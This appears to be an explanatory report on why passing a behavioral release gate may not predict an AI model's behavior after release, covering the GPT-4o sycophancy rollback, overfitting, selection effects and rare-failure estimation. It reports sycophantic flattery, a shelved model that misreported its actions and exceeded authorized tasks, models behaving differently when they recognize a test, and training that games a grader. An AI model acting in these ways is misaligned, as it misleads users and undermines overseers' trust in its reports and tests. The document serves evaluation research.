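# Measuring the gap between release-gate pass rates and model behavior after release

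## What a behavioral release gate is, and how a model can pass one and still misbehave

Companies that offer AI chatbots update their models several times a year. A release gate is a test that a model update must pass before the developer releases it. Behavioral gates check how a model treats users, including whether it flatters them, deceives them or gives them unsafe advice. The gate pass rate is the share of test cases on which the model behaves acceptably, and the failure rate is the remainder. When the pass rate rises from one version to the next, developers expect users to encounter the bad behavior less often. Checking this requires separate measurements, and developers have published few of the figures needed.

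### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In the spring of 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that had looked good in review, and withdrew it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2, 2025), the rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Staff watched early usage and user feedback for two days, and by Sunday they had concluded that the model was not behaving as they expected. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places ahead of every conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Fortune reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted on Tuesday afternoon that the rollback was complete for free users but not yet for paying users.

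The fault was sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), describes a user who asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea. ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". OpenAI also found the model validating doubts, fueling anger and urging impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first and shorter statement on the episode. The company's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, had ruled out sycophancy before the episode.

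### How the update got through review

OpenAI's review at the time began with offline evaluations, which are tests on fixed sets of prompts, run without live users. They covered mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness, and OpenAI treated the scores as a proxy for how useful people would find the model. Experts inside the company also talked to each new version, which they called a "vibe check", to catch problems the automated tests had missed.

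OpenAI's safety evaluations could block a launch, so they were release gates in the strict sense. Most of them covered harm that a malicious user might try to do with the model's help, but OpenAI also tested answers to high-stakes questions about subjects such as suicide and health. For models that might be at the frontier of capability, it also checked for severe risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and brought in red teams, who deliberately attack a model to find its weaknesses. OpenAI also had tests for hallucination (confident invention of facts) and deception, but it used them more to track progress than to block a release, so they were not gates in the strict sense.

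The last step was a small A/B test, in which OpenAI gave the new version to some users while others kept the old one, and compared how the two groups responded. OpenAI looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two side-by-side answers people preferred, and usage patterns. These measures record whether people liked an answer, not whether it was honest.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries, whose newspaper interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, describe how the company used these stages to choose among many versions of the April update, each with a slightly different training recipe. Engineers kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety evaluations and put those into A/B tests. Four employees said that people in the test liked the answers from one version, known internally as HH, better and returned to the chatbot on more days. The team responsible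 for ChatGPT's tone then ran its vibe check and thought HH felt off.

The two accounts differ on how clear that warning was. OpenAI says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, but some testers worried more about tone and style, and some felt the behavior was "slightly off". Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the tone team had set up a Slack channel specifically to discuss sycophancy. In both accounts, the people deciding had good scores and happy test users in favor of launching, and an unquantified impression against it. They launched, and OpenAI later said that was the wrong decision.

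The programmer and blogger Simon Willison compared OpenAI's account to a good postmortem of a service outage. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, Willison (2025) writes that OpenAI's biggest mistake was letting automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule its testers' vibe checks. That seems right for this launch, but it is harder to turn into a rule because OpenAI doesn't report how often its testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out fine.

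The A/B test deserves more suspicion than it usually gets in retellings. During reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, a set of reward signals scores the model's responses, and training makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely. For the April update, OpenAI added a reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its early assessment was that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had limited sycophancy. The A/B test involved new users and conversations, but it also relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so it measured something close to what training had already pushed the model towards. If people reward flattery in the training data, they will probably reward it in the A/B test as well, and a company that picks the best-liked of several candidate models will tend to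 pick one that flatters users.

### Behavior as grounds for stopping a launch

After the rollback, OpenAI committed to treating behavior problems, including those with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality, as reasons to block a launch. It said it would do so even when A/B results looked good, and would rely on proxy measurements or qualitative signals when it had nothing better. It also said it was adding sycophancy evaluations to the deployment process and would give some launches an opt-in "alpha" phase, in which volunteers try the model early and give feedback.

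Concerns about a model's behavior have since stopped at least one release. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in some internal tests the model did not accurately disclose what it had done, and that it tended to go beyond the tasks it was authorized to do. OpenAI's head of safety systems said that it "didn't quite meet the bar", a phrase CBS News also used in the headline of *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026). The case is good evidence that the commitment has some force. It cannot show whether the tests predict behavior in public, because an unreleased model has no public behavior to compare with its scores.

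### Three failure rates

A claim that a model "fails less often" can refer to any of three quantities, and much confusion comes from sliding between them.

The failure rate on the gate is the share of the gate's test cases on which the model misbehaves. The failure rate on a fresh sample is the same share, measured on test cases or real conversations that were not used to train, tune or choose the model. The production rate is how often the misbehavior occurs in real use, usually given per 100,000 model responses.

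In a hypothetical example, a sycophancy gate has 500 prompts. The old model fails on 100 of them (20%) and the updated model fails on 10 (2%). On 500 new prompts of the same kind, the old model again fails 20% of the time, but the updated model fails 8% of the time. In live traffic, the developer finds 300 sycophantic responses per 100,000 from the old model and 150 per 100,000 from the updated one. The developer could truthfully announce that the update cut the failure rate by 90% on the gate, by 60% on the new prompts or by 50% in live traffic.

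The production rates in the example are far lower than the test rates, but that alone doesn't indicate a problem with the gate. Most people ask a chatbot for things like recipes, code and spelling, where flattery rarely comes up, while sycophancy tests use prompts written to invite it. This difference between test inputs and real-world inputs is called distribution shift.

The mix of topics in a test can greatly change the rate of misbehavior it measures. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, studied conversations in which people sought personal guidance. It found sycophantic behavior in 9% of the conversations overall, 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality (quoted in Willison, *7 posts tagged “sycophancy”*). A test with only spiritual questions would have measured a rate about four times the overall one for the same system.

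Anthropic used an automatic classifier to check whether Claude was willing to push back in those conversations, held its position under challenge, gave praise in proportion to merit and spoke frankly. The classifier is a grader, meaning a person or model that labels each response as acceptable or not. All three failure rates depend on a grader, and graders make mistakes and change over time. Google's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card*, for instance, mentions continuing work on the company's automated evaluations to reduce false positives and false negatives, along with updates to the sets of test queries. Such improvements can change a failure rate even when the model stays the same.

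The model under test may also differ from the product. Anthropic and OpenAI ran safety tests on each other's models through their developer interfaces, and Anthropic cautioned that many of its findings would not carry over to ChatGPT, which can include extra instructions and safety filters. Such a difference may have played a part in the April 2025 episode. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on it cites Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI model designer, who said that the update had launched with a system message that had unintended effects on behavior. OpenAI does not say whether it ran its offline evaluations with that message. If not, it tested a slightly different system from the one users got.

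### Coverage gaps and overfitting gaps

OpenAI said it missed the problem in April 2025 because it had no deployment evaluation that tracked sycophancy. It was researching related matters such as emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of the release process. This is a coverage gap, meaning that the gate missed a failure because none of its tests covered that behavior or situation. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, also wrote in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now* that the company "hadn't run the right tests". Such a test was feasible, since Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022, as Hill and Valentino-DeVries note.

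An overfitting gap is the part of a measured improvement that appears on the gate but not on a fresh sample of the same kind. In the invented example, the gain was 18 points on the gate and 12 on a fresh sample, so the gap was six points. The GPT-4o update cannot have had an overfitting gap on sycophancy, because there was no sycophancy score to improve. A developer closes a coverage gap by writing a test for the missing behavior, whereas exposing overfitting requires cases the developer has not already worked with, not another run of the existing test.

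Adler also asked what the tests would have shown if OpenAI had run them. A developer can test for the right behavior and still set the passing mark too low. The version that OpenAI restored, a March release known internally as GG, was sycophantic too, and Altman said that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too flattering. OpenAI kept GG to preserve its gains in mathematics, science and coding. A gate that required only that each update be no more sycophantic than the last might well have stopped HH, but it would still have passed any update as sycophantic as GG.

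Making a release depend on a test creates a new problem, because the people building the model want it to pass and can see the score.

The crudest way to overfit is to train on the test prompts, which can happen by accident when a prompt set leaks into the training data. A more common way is to study the prompts that a model failed, write training examples that resemble them, and run the gate again. The model will learn some general behavior from these examples, but some of what it learns will apply only to the phrasings and situations that the test writers thought of. Adjusting the system prompt or the weights on the reward signals until the model passes has the same effect, even if no test prompt enters the training data.

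Choosing among candidates also inflates the score, even if nobody does anything that looks like cheating. Suppose a developer runs ten versions of a model on a gate of 200 prompts, and each version has a long-run failure rate of 5%. Each will fail on ten prompts on average, but some will fail on fewer by chance. If their failures are independent, the best of the ten will typically fail on only five or six, a rate just under 3%. If the developer ships that version and reports the 3%, its failure rate on a fresh sample will still be about 5%. OpenAI makes this kind of selection when it keeps the handful of candidates with the highest evaluation scores, which is not an unusual practice.

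The standard precaution is to keep some test data away from the model's developers. Google's guidance for people who build on its models lists held-out data as a requirement for assurance evaluations, which it separates from external evaluations, where independent experts can design the tests themselves. Outside testers have usually had to give the developer their prompts in order to run them. Google DeepMind (2026) describes a "double-blind" arrangement in which specialized cloud computing hides the prompts from Google and the model's weights from the evaluator. This addresses training on the test but does less about selection, because a developer who learns the score after every attempt can still keep the highest-scoring version without seeing the questions.

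OpenAI has been in this position with sycophancy since May 2025, when it began adding the missing evaluations. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* reports the company's claim that GPT-5 reduced sycophancy by more than two-thirds compared with its predecessor. To interpret that claim, readers need to know which of the failure rates fell.

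## Defining the gap and estimating it

OpenAI's claim about GPT-5 compares two models. To find an overfitting gap, a developer also has to compare two tests, which takes four failure rates. The old model and the updated model each take the gate, and each take a fresh test made of new prompts written to the same specification. Let G₀ and G₁ be the old and updated models' failure rates on the gate, and F₀ and F₁ their failure rates on the fresh test. Then:

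gap = (G₀ − G₁) − (F₀ − F₁)

Each bracket is the improvement on one test, and statisticians call the result a difference in differences. In a new invented example, each test has 500 prompts:

| | Gate | Fresh test |
|---|---|---|
| Old model's failure rate | 20% | 22% |
| Updated model's failure rate | 2% | 12% |
| Improvement | 18 points | 10 points |

The updated model fails 2% of the time on the gate and 12% on the fresh test, a difference of 10 points. The old model also fails 2 points more often on the fresh test, which suggests that the new prompts are slightly harder. Subtracting those 2 points leaves a gap of 8 points. The updated model's scores alone cannot separate overfitting from a difference between the tests. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) makes the same argument about image classifiers.

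The subtraction is fair only if the extra difficulty lowers both models' pass rates by the same number of points. The old model also has to be a clean baseline. If the developer had already tuned it on the gate, the formula measures only the overfitting that the update added.

Expressed as ratios, the same figures show that failures fell by a factor of 10 on the gate and 1.8 on the fresh test. Ratios are more useful than differences when the two settings have very different base rates. Suppose failures fall from 20% to 2% on a gate and from 0.2% to 0.02% in live traffic. Subtracting the live drop from the gate drop gives a gap of nearly 18 percentage points, even though failures fell tenfold in both settings.

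### How precise the estimate is

With each of the four rates measured on 500 independent cases, the standard error of the gap is the square root of the sum of the four values of p(1 − p)/500, where p is the failure rate. That comes to 3.0 points. The 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, runs from about 2 to 14 points. Some overfitting is likely, but it could be trivial or account for most of the gain on the gate.

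The ratios are even less precise. The improvement on the gate is 5.5 times the improvement on the fresh test, with a 95% interval of roughly 2.7 to 11. More than three-quarters of the variance on a logarithmic scale comes from the updated model's failure count on the gate, which is only ten.

These intervals don't account for both models answering the same prompts. In *The Ladder* (2015), a paper on machine learning competition leaderboards, Blum and Hardt recommend a paired test, which compares two models prompt by prompt. It is much more sensitive when the models tend to fail on the same prompts. In the invented example, if the old model had also failed every prompt that the updated model failed, the interval would narrow to about 4 to 12 points.

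Similarity among the prompts has the opposite effect. Test writers often produce a batch by varying one template, and a model that fails one variant will probably fail others. If each set of 500 prompts contained 50 families of ten variants, with a correlation of 0.3 between results in the same family, the set would be about as informative as 135 independent prompts. The interval would then run from about −3 to 19 points, so the developer could not rule out a gap of zero.

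### Other explanations for a gap

Sampling error is the easiest rival explanation to check, since the interval measures it and more prompts reduce it. Distribution shift takes more planning, because people who write a second batch of prompts months after the first will drift in topic, length and tone, however carefully they follow the specification. A developer can avoid this by writing one large pool at the start and splitting it at random into a gate and a fresh test before training begins, so that the two differ only by chance. If it's too late for that, the old model's scores show whether the fresh test is harder overall, but not whether it is harder for the updated model in particular. That could happen if the fresh prompts were longer and the update had made the model worse at long conversations. Comparing the models within each topic and length helps find such cases.

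If the grader changed between the two tests, evaluators can correct for this by running one version of the grader over all four sets of responses, provided the responses were saved.

System safeguards, such as the filters in a live product, can also create a gap when only one setting has them. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, controlled for this by using the same full set of safeguards when they compared OpenAI models' behavior on public conversations with their behavior in production. Their comparison therefore describes the deployed system rather than the model alone. That is the right choice for predicting what users will see, but it is less suited to judging whether training changed the model, because safeguards that block behavior limit what developers can learn about how a model would act without them, as OpenAI's *How we measure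 alignment* points out.

Evaluation awareness is harder to control for. If a model recognizes the gate as a test more readily than the fresh prompts, it may behave differently on the two for reasons unrelated to overfitting. OpenAI warns that this can lead a developer to overestimate or underestimate misbehavior in production. Testing the old model doesn't necessarily cancel the effect, because a newer model may spot artificial details that its predecessor missed. A developer can compare the share of responses whose written reasoning mentions a test across the four sets, then recalculate the gap without those responses. This check misses cases where a model recognizes a test but doesn't mention it in its reasoning.

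New prompts cannot reveal overfitting to the grader if the same grader scores them. Suppose a sycophancy grader accepts any answer that contains some criticism, and training has taught the model to add one critical sentence to its usual flattery. This satisfies the grader as well on new prompts as on old ones, so measured failure rates drop equally on both tests and the measured gap is zero, even though the model still flatters users.

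To detect overfitting to the grader, the developer needs a grader that played no part in training or selection. People could label a sample of the saved responses without knowing which model wrote them. They should label responses from both models, because a higher failure rate on one model's responses could mean only that people are stricter than the old grader. If the failure rate falls from 20% to 2% according to the old grader, but from 24% to 14% according to human labels on the same responses, then 8 points of the 18-point improvement appear only under the old grader.

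Sheahan and Carroll ranked 15 models from four companies using an automatic judge from OpenAI's GPT-5 family. When they replaced it with a judge that used OpenAI's o3, only 5 of the 105 pairs of models changed order. The ranking therefore depended little on which of these two judges they used, but both are OpenAI models and could make the same mistakes. Sheahan and Carroll also raise the possibility that the first judge favored its own company's models.

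### How selection changes a score

When a developer keeps the highest-scoring of ten equally good models, its score will on average overstate its true pass rate. If the true pass rate is p and the gate has n independent cases, chance alone gives each model's score a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). The best of ten independent scores is on average about 1.54 standard deviations above the true rate. With 500 cases and a true pass rate of 90%, the standard deviation is 1.3 percentage points, so choosing the best of ten adds about 2 points.

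Two points of inflation can matter a great deal near a passing mark. If the gate requires 92%, each of these models has only about an 8% chance of passing, but there is a little over a 50% chance that at least one of the ten will pass. Trying 100 models instead of ten raises the average inflation only from 2.1 to 3.4 points, while keeping ten models and using a gate with 5,000 cases cuts it to about 0.7. The inflation will usually be smaller in practice, because versions of one model tend to fail the same prompts and their scores rise and fall together. If the candidates differ in quality, part of the winner's lead is real.

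Selecting prompts can distort scores far more than selecting models. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of failing on each of 10,000 prompts. The developer runs it once and makes a gate from the 500 or so prompts it fails. When the developer runs the same model on those prompts again, it will fail only about 25 of them, so its pass rate on the gate rises from 0% to about 95% with no change to the model. If the developer had tried a fix between the two runs, they could easily credit it with the improvement, even if it had no effect.

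This is regression to the mean. Results selected for being extreme tend to be less extreme the next time. The size of the effect depends on how much the prompts differ in their chance of failing. If the model has a 1% chance of failing on 9,000 of the prompts and a 50% chance on the other 1,000, the first run yields about 590 failures, and the model fails about 43% of those prompts again on the second run. In general, the expected second-run failure rate for prompts that failed the first time is the average of p² divided by the average of p, where p is now each prompt's chance of failing and both averages are taken over all the prompts. The effect disappears only if the original failures were certain to recur.

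For many prompts, whether a model fails on a given try is partly luck. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five small open models 313 harmful requests, without trying to get around the models' safety training. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, always choosing the most probable next token (a word or part of a word), it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 responses to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74%. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

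The developer can fix this by rerunning the old model on the finished gate, preferably with several responses per prompt, and using that second score as its baseline. The developer should also build the fresh test by the same rule, from new conversations on which the old model failed once. Otherwise the gate will contain unusually many of the old model's particular weaknesses, and almost any different model will look better on it than elsewhere. OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a safety test built from production conversations on which earlier models did badly, raises both problems.

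### Using the same test many times

Using a gate repeatedly creates a further problem, because each score can influence the design of the next model. Statisticians distinguish sharply between models chosen before anyone looks at the test and models chosen in response to earlier scores.

Suppose a developer fixes k models in advance and tests them on n cases drawn independently from one distribution. Blum and Hardt give the standard bound of 2k·exp(−2ε²n) on the chance that any of the k scores differs from its true rate by more than ε. With 500 cases and 95% confidence, the error is at most 6.1 percentage points for one model, 7.7 for ten and 9.1 for 100. These margins are wide because the bound holds for any failure rate, but they grow slowly with the number of models.

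When the choice of each model can depend on earlier scores, the possible error is much larger. Blum and Hardt show this by attacking a competition that scores yes-or-no answers against a hidden key. The attacker submits many sets of random answers, keeps those that do no worse than chance, and combines them by majority vote. These sets agree with the key slightly more than half the time, and the vote adds up the accidental agreements. In a simulation with 12,000 random labels, 4,000 of which determined the public score, the combined answers did much better than chance on those 4,000 but were right only about half the time on the other 8,000.

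The error from this attack grows in proportion to √(k/n), so 100 times as many submissions can produce ten times the error. No developer submits random answers to a safety gate, and ordinary development will produce much less error than a deliberate attack. But the attacker needs only total scores, not the answer key, so double-blind testing alone cannot rule out this kind of overfitting.

Revealing less about each result helps a great deal. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues show in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) that short answers limit overfitting. If everything a developer has learned from a test fits in b bits, there are at most 2ᵇ possible histories, so an error bound has to cover only the models those histories could lead to.

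If a gate reports only "pass" or "fail", a developer who tries up to ten models and stops at the first pass has seen only failures before each new attempt. The results therefore can't influence which model comes next, and the 7.7-point bound for ten fixed models still applies. If the developer continues after a pass, the results can lead to as many as 1,023 different models, and the bound rises to 10.3 points. Neither bound holds if the developer reads the failed prompts, because they provide far more information than a pass or fail.

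Dwork and colleagues also designed a reusable holdout, a test set that a developer can consult many times through a program. The developer works freely with one set of data while the program keeps another hidden. Each time the developer asks about a model, the program compares the model's average scores on the two sets. If they differ by less than a threshold with random noise added, the program returns the visible set's score, so the developer learns only that this score is about right. If they differ by more, the program returns the hidden set's score with noise added and deducts one unit from a budget. The program stops returning scores when the budget runs out.

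With this method, the number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the hidden set, provided that few of them reveal overfitting by the developer. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) describes that limit as a number of "bad" hypotheses that grows at most quadratically with the size of the holdout set. However, the constants make the guarantee impractical for a behavioral gate. By the theorem's formula, 100 answers accurate to within 5 points, with 95% confidence and a budget of ten, would require about 55 million hidden cases. The method may well work with far fewer, since worst-case proofs are often loose, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

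Blum and Hardt's Ladder is simpler. It publishes a new score only if a submission beats the best score so far by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score, so a participant can't accumulate small accidental gains. For k submissions and n cases, its worst-case error is on the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), which grows far more slowly with k than the error the attack causes on an ordinary leaderboard. This guarantee is also weak at the size of a typical gate. With 500 cases and 100 submissions, it allows an error of more than 40 points.

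Blum and Hardt also replayed 1,785 submissions from a real photo-quality competition and got nearly the same rankings as the original leaderboard. Because that competition had shown little overfitting, the result is better evidence that the Ladder does no harm than that it protects a test that is used repeatedly. The Ladder's design suggests why repeated testing sometimes causes less overfitting than the theory allows. People who check only whether a new model clearly beats the last one are already following roughly the same rule.

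Its guarantee assumes that each participant has one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of test cases needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds. Several teams at one company that consulted the same gate separately and then shared their results would be much like one participant with several accounts.

The reusable holdout and the Ladder both assume that test cases are independent draws from one distribution. They protect a score's accuracy as an estimate of behavior on more cases of the same kind. Even with perfect protection, the score can be misleading if prompt writers worked from a few templates or if users ask about different things.

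### Behaviors too rare for a gate to detect

Many of the failures that worry developers occur in fewer than one in a thousand responses. A model with a true failure rate of 300 per 100,000 has about a 5% chance of passing all 1,000 test cases. A perfect score on 1,000 cases therefore shows, with 95% confidence, only that the rate is below about 300 per 100,000. Dividing three by the number of cases gives this upper bound as a rule of thumb. Sheahan and Carroll use the same arithmetic to calculate that 100,000 conversations have a 95% chance of including at least one failure if the true rate is roughly 3 per 100,000.

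Comparing two rare rates takes even more data. A developer would need about 235,000 responses from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 20 to 10 per 100,000 at the usual 5% significance level.

An estimate from a small sample can also be far too low or far too high. If the true rate is 1 per 100,000 and the developer draws 1,000 responses, the estimate will be zero 99% of the time. Most of the rest of the time it will be 100 per 100,000, a hundred times too high. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) describes such severe underestimation and overestimation as a basic weakness of direct sampling.

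Grader mistakes also matter more at these rates. Suppose a grader catches 90% of real failures and wrongly flags 0.1% of acceptable responses. At a true rate of 100 failures per 100,000 responses, it will report about 190. If an update halves the true rate, the reported rate will fall to about 145, a drop of 24% rather than 50%. A developer who had seen failures halve on the gate might mistake this effect of grader error for evidence that much of the improvement had not reached users.

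Importance sampling offers a way to measure rare failures with fewer responses. The developer deliberately samples from a source that produces more failures, then corrects for having done so. In language models, the source is often a second version of the model, called the proposal model, that misbehaves more readily. The estimate for one prompt is:

estimated failure rate = (1/k) × the sum, over k sampled responses, of h(x) × p(x)/q(x)

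Here h(x) is 1 if response x is a failure and 0 otherwise, p(x) is the probability that the model under test writes x, and q(x) is the probability that the proposal model writes it. Both p(x) and q(x) can be computed by multiplying the probabilities that the corresponding model assigns to each successive token in the response.

Suppose the model under test fails once in 10,000 responses, and the proposal model fails once in five and writes each kind of failure 2,000 times as often. Among 1,000 responses from the proposal model, about 200 will be failures. Each counts as 1/2,000 of a failure, so the estimated failure rate is 0.1 in 1,000, or one in 10,000. On average, the correction removes the bias exactly, but only if the proposal model has some chance of writing every failure that the model under test might write.

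Angell and colleagues build their proposal model by steering. They find the average difference between a model's internal activity on safe and unsafe examples, then add a scaled version of that difference to the model's activity as it writes. To keep the proposal model close to the original, they can blend the two models' probabilities or use the unsafe version for only the first part of a response. They report matching direct sampling's estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer responses, including estimates of rates around 10 per 100,000 from 500 samples. They also tested sycophancy and hallucination in two models, using 20 leading questions for each, and found that importance sampling was at least as accurate as direct sampling at every sample size.

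Their check is weakest for very rare failures, where the method would be most useful. They compared their estimates with 10,000 direct samples per prompt and left out prompts on which direct sampling found no failures. If 10 of the 10,000 samples are failures, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 48 to 184 per 100,000. They report an estimate of five in a trillion for one prompt, which is far too low to verify this way. The method also requires access to the model's weights, which a developer has but an outside evaluator usually lacks.

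Even with a suitable proposal model, a few responses can dominate an importance-sampling estimate. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) notes that this makes the variance large, and that any sample of practical size can miss failures that the proposal model rarely writes. Its main estimate therefore uses extrapolation. It measures failures in an amplified version of the model and assumes that the logarithm of the failure rate changes linearly between that version and the original. It then uses importance sampling on the same responses as a cross-check. Close agreement would be encouraging, because the importance-sampling estimate does not depend on the linearity assumption.

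A forum post, *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, reports that another method of extrapolating between two versions of a model needed up to 30 times fewer responses than direct sampling. The test measured how well the method identified which harmful prompts would succeed at least once in 100,000 attempts. This helps find dangerous prompts, but a method can rank prompts correctly and still misestimate their failure rates.

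Some researchers do not use a proposal model. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model, but periodically shift their sampling towards unfinished responses whose internal signals suggest that a failure is coming. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) instead fits a statistical distribution to the model's internal activity and calculates how much of that distribution would lead to the unwanted output. This can give an estimate even when nobody can find an input that causes the failure, whereas importance sampling will probably return zero in that situation. The method assumes that parts of the internal activity are independent, and *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) warns that the estimate can be biased when they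 are not.

Developers can apply the same correction to the choice of conversations. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) concentrates its sampling on inputs more likely to cause errors and mixes in the original distribution to keep the weights bounded. If a tenth of the sample comes from the original distribution, no input has a weight above ten.

Suppose a classifier flags 1,000 of 100,000 live conversations. The developer grades all 1,000 and finds 80 failures, then grades a random 1,000 of the other 99,000 and finds one. Each conversation in the random sample represents 99, so that one failure counts as 99. The estimated rate is therefore 179 per 100,000, and more than half of it comes from a single conversation. Without this weighting, the developer would either count only the flagged failures and report 80 per 100,000, or divide all 81 failures by the 2,000 graded conversations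 and report more than 4,000 per 100,000.

An accurate failure rate for one prompt is also a poor guide to the rate across all users. Angell and colleagues had another model reword harmful requests without trying to make them more effective. For one request to Phi-4, the estimated chance of a harmful answer rose from about one in a million to 19% under the most harmful of 25 rewordings. Picking the highest of 25 estimates exaggerates such contrasts, for the same reason that picking the best of ten models does. But Angell and colleagues also sampled directly from the rewordings with the highest estimates, and harmful answers did appear sooner.

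Because failures concentrate in a few prompts, they can also appear after release simply because there are more conversations. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict such failures from a small test. They estimate each test prompt's probability of producing the behavior, then use the ten highest probabilities to extrapolate the highest probability in a much larger set. For requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, and 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure.

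Jones and colleagues assume that the test prompts and the prompts after release come from the same distribution. Even then, a model that isn't overfitted can pass every case on a gate and still fail after release. For example, a model that fails once in 100,000 responses will most likely pass a 1,000-case gate, and will then produce about ten failures in every million responses.

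## Fresh copies of established capability tests

The most careful comparisons of old and fresh tests come from capability tests, which measure whether a model can do a task rather than how it treats users. Researchers have rebuilt several well-known tests using the original procedures and run existing models on both versions. As with new gate prompts, a model could score lower on the fresh version because it overfit to the original or because the new questions are harder.

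### New images for old classifiers

For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Benjamin Recht and three colleagues at Berkeley rebuilt CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two tests in which a model has to name the object in a picture. Researchers had competed on both tests for almost ten years, often choosing a model's settings by its test score, so overfitting seemed likely.

For ImageNet, the team went back to the photo site Flickr and considered only images uploaded at around the same time as the originals. They hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to select the images in grids of 48 that showed a given object, such as a goldfish. At least ten workers saw each image, and the share who selected it (its selection frequency) indicated how clearly it showed the object. The team then picked ten images for each category, 10,000 in all, so that the selection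 frequencies matched those of the original test. The new CIFAR-10 test had 2,000 images.

Every model's accuracy fell on the new images, by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10, far more than the sampling error of about one point. The best ImageNet model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%.

But the models finished in almost the same order on the new tests, and Recht and colleagues based their case against overfitting on this. Each point of improvement on the old ImageNet test went with 1.11 points on the new one, and each point on CIFAR-10 went with 1.69, so the newer models' lead grew. If years of tuning had inflated the scores, that lead should have shrunk or vanished, because the newest models came after the most rounds of tuning.

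Those two figures overstate how well the newer models held up, since a model close to 100% accuracy has little room to fall. The best CIFAR-10 model lost only 2.9 points, but its failure rate nearly tripled, from 1.6% to 4.5%. A weaker model that started at 85.6% accuracy lost 12.5 points, which slightly less than doubled its failure rate.

Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of test difficulty that gets around this problem. In it, each image has a difficulty, each classifier has a skill, and the chance of a correct answer depends on the skill minus the difficulty. Each accuracy can be converted to the number of standard deviations that would cut off that share of a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 98.4% becomes 2.14. If the new images are harder by a fixed amount and no more varied in difficulty, every classifier should drop by the same distance on this scale. The team highlights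 seven CIFAR-10 models and eight ImageNet models. The CIFAR-10 models, with original accuracies from 85.6% to 98.4%, all drop by between 0.4 and 0.5, as they would on a uniformly harder test. The ImageNet models drop by 0.31 to 0.36, with slightly larger drops for the newer ones. Either a little overfitting or a wider spread of difficulty could explain that difference.

Recht and colleagues acknowledge that unchanged rankings don't rule out tuning that inflated every model's score by about the same amount, since that would not change the order either.

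They also showed how easily a copy can turn out harder or easier than intended. Compared with the original test, average accuracy was 2.1 points higher when they kept only the images with the highest selection frequencies, 3.2 points lower when they accepted any image that at least 70% of workers had selected, and 11.8 points lower with the matched images. All three sets came from the same pool, and the team had checked the labels by hand.

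### How the matching made the test harder

*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) traced most of the ImageNet drop to the matching step. Ten workers give only a rough estimate of how clear an image is, and the Flickr candidates were probably less clear on average than the ImageNet images, which had already been filtered once. Among images that scored 75%, a Flickr candidate was therefore more likely to have been overrated and an ImageNet image more likely to have been underrated, so matching the scores paired ImageNet images with less clear Flickr ones.

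They compare this to matching a pile of fair coins to a pile of rigged coins that always land heads. If someone flips every coin ten times, a few of the fair ones will land heads all ten times. Their records will be identical to those of the rigged coins, and only more flips will show that they are fair.

Engstrom and colleagues collected new judgments from 40 workers per image. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones. In the first study, the new images had scored slightly higher, at 73% compared with 71% for the originals. After correcting for the bias, Engstrom and colleagues estimated that about eight points of the 11.7-point drop in accuracy arose because the new images were accidentally harder, despite the unusual care taken in making the copy. The remaining 3.6 points, give or take 1.5, could be due to overfitting or some other difference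 between the two sets of images.

### Public and private scores on Kaggle

Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions, usually avoids the copying problem by splitting one test set at random into a public and a private part. Participants submit answers for the whole set but see only their score on the public part, and their score on the private part decides the winner. When the split is random, any systematic gap between the two scores points to overfitting.

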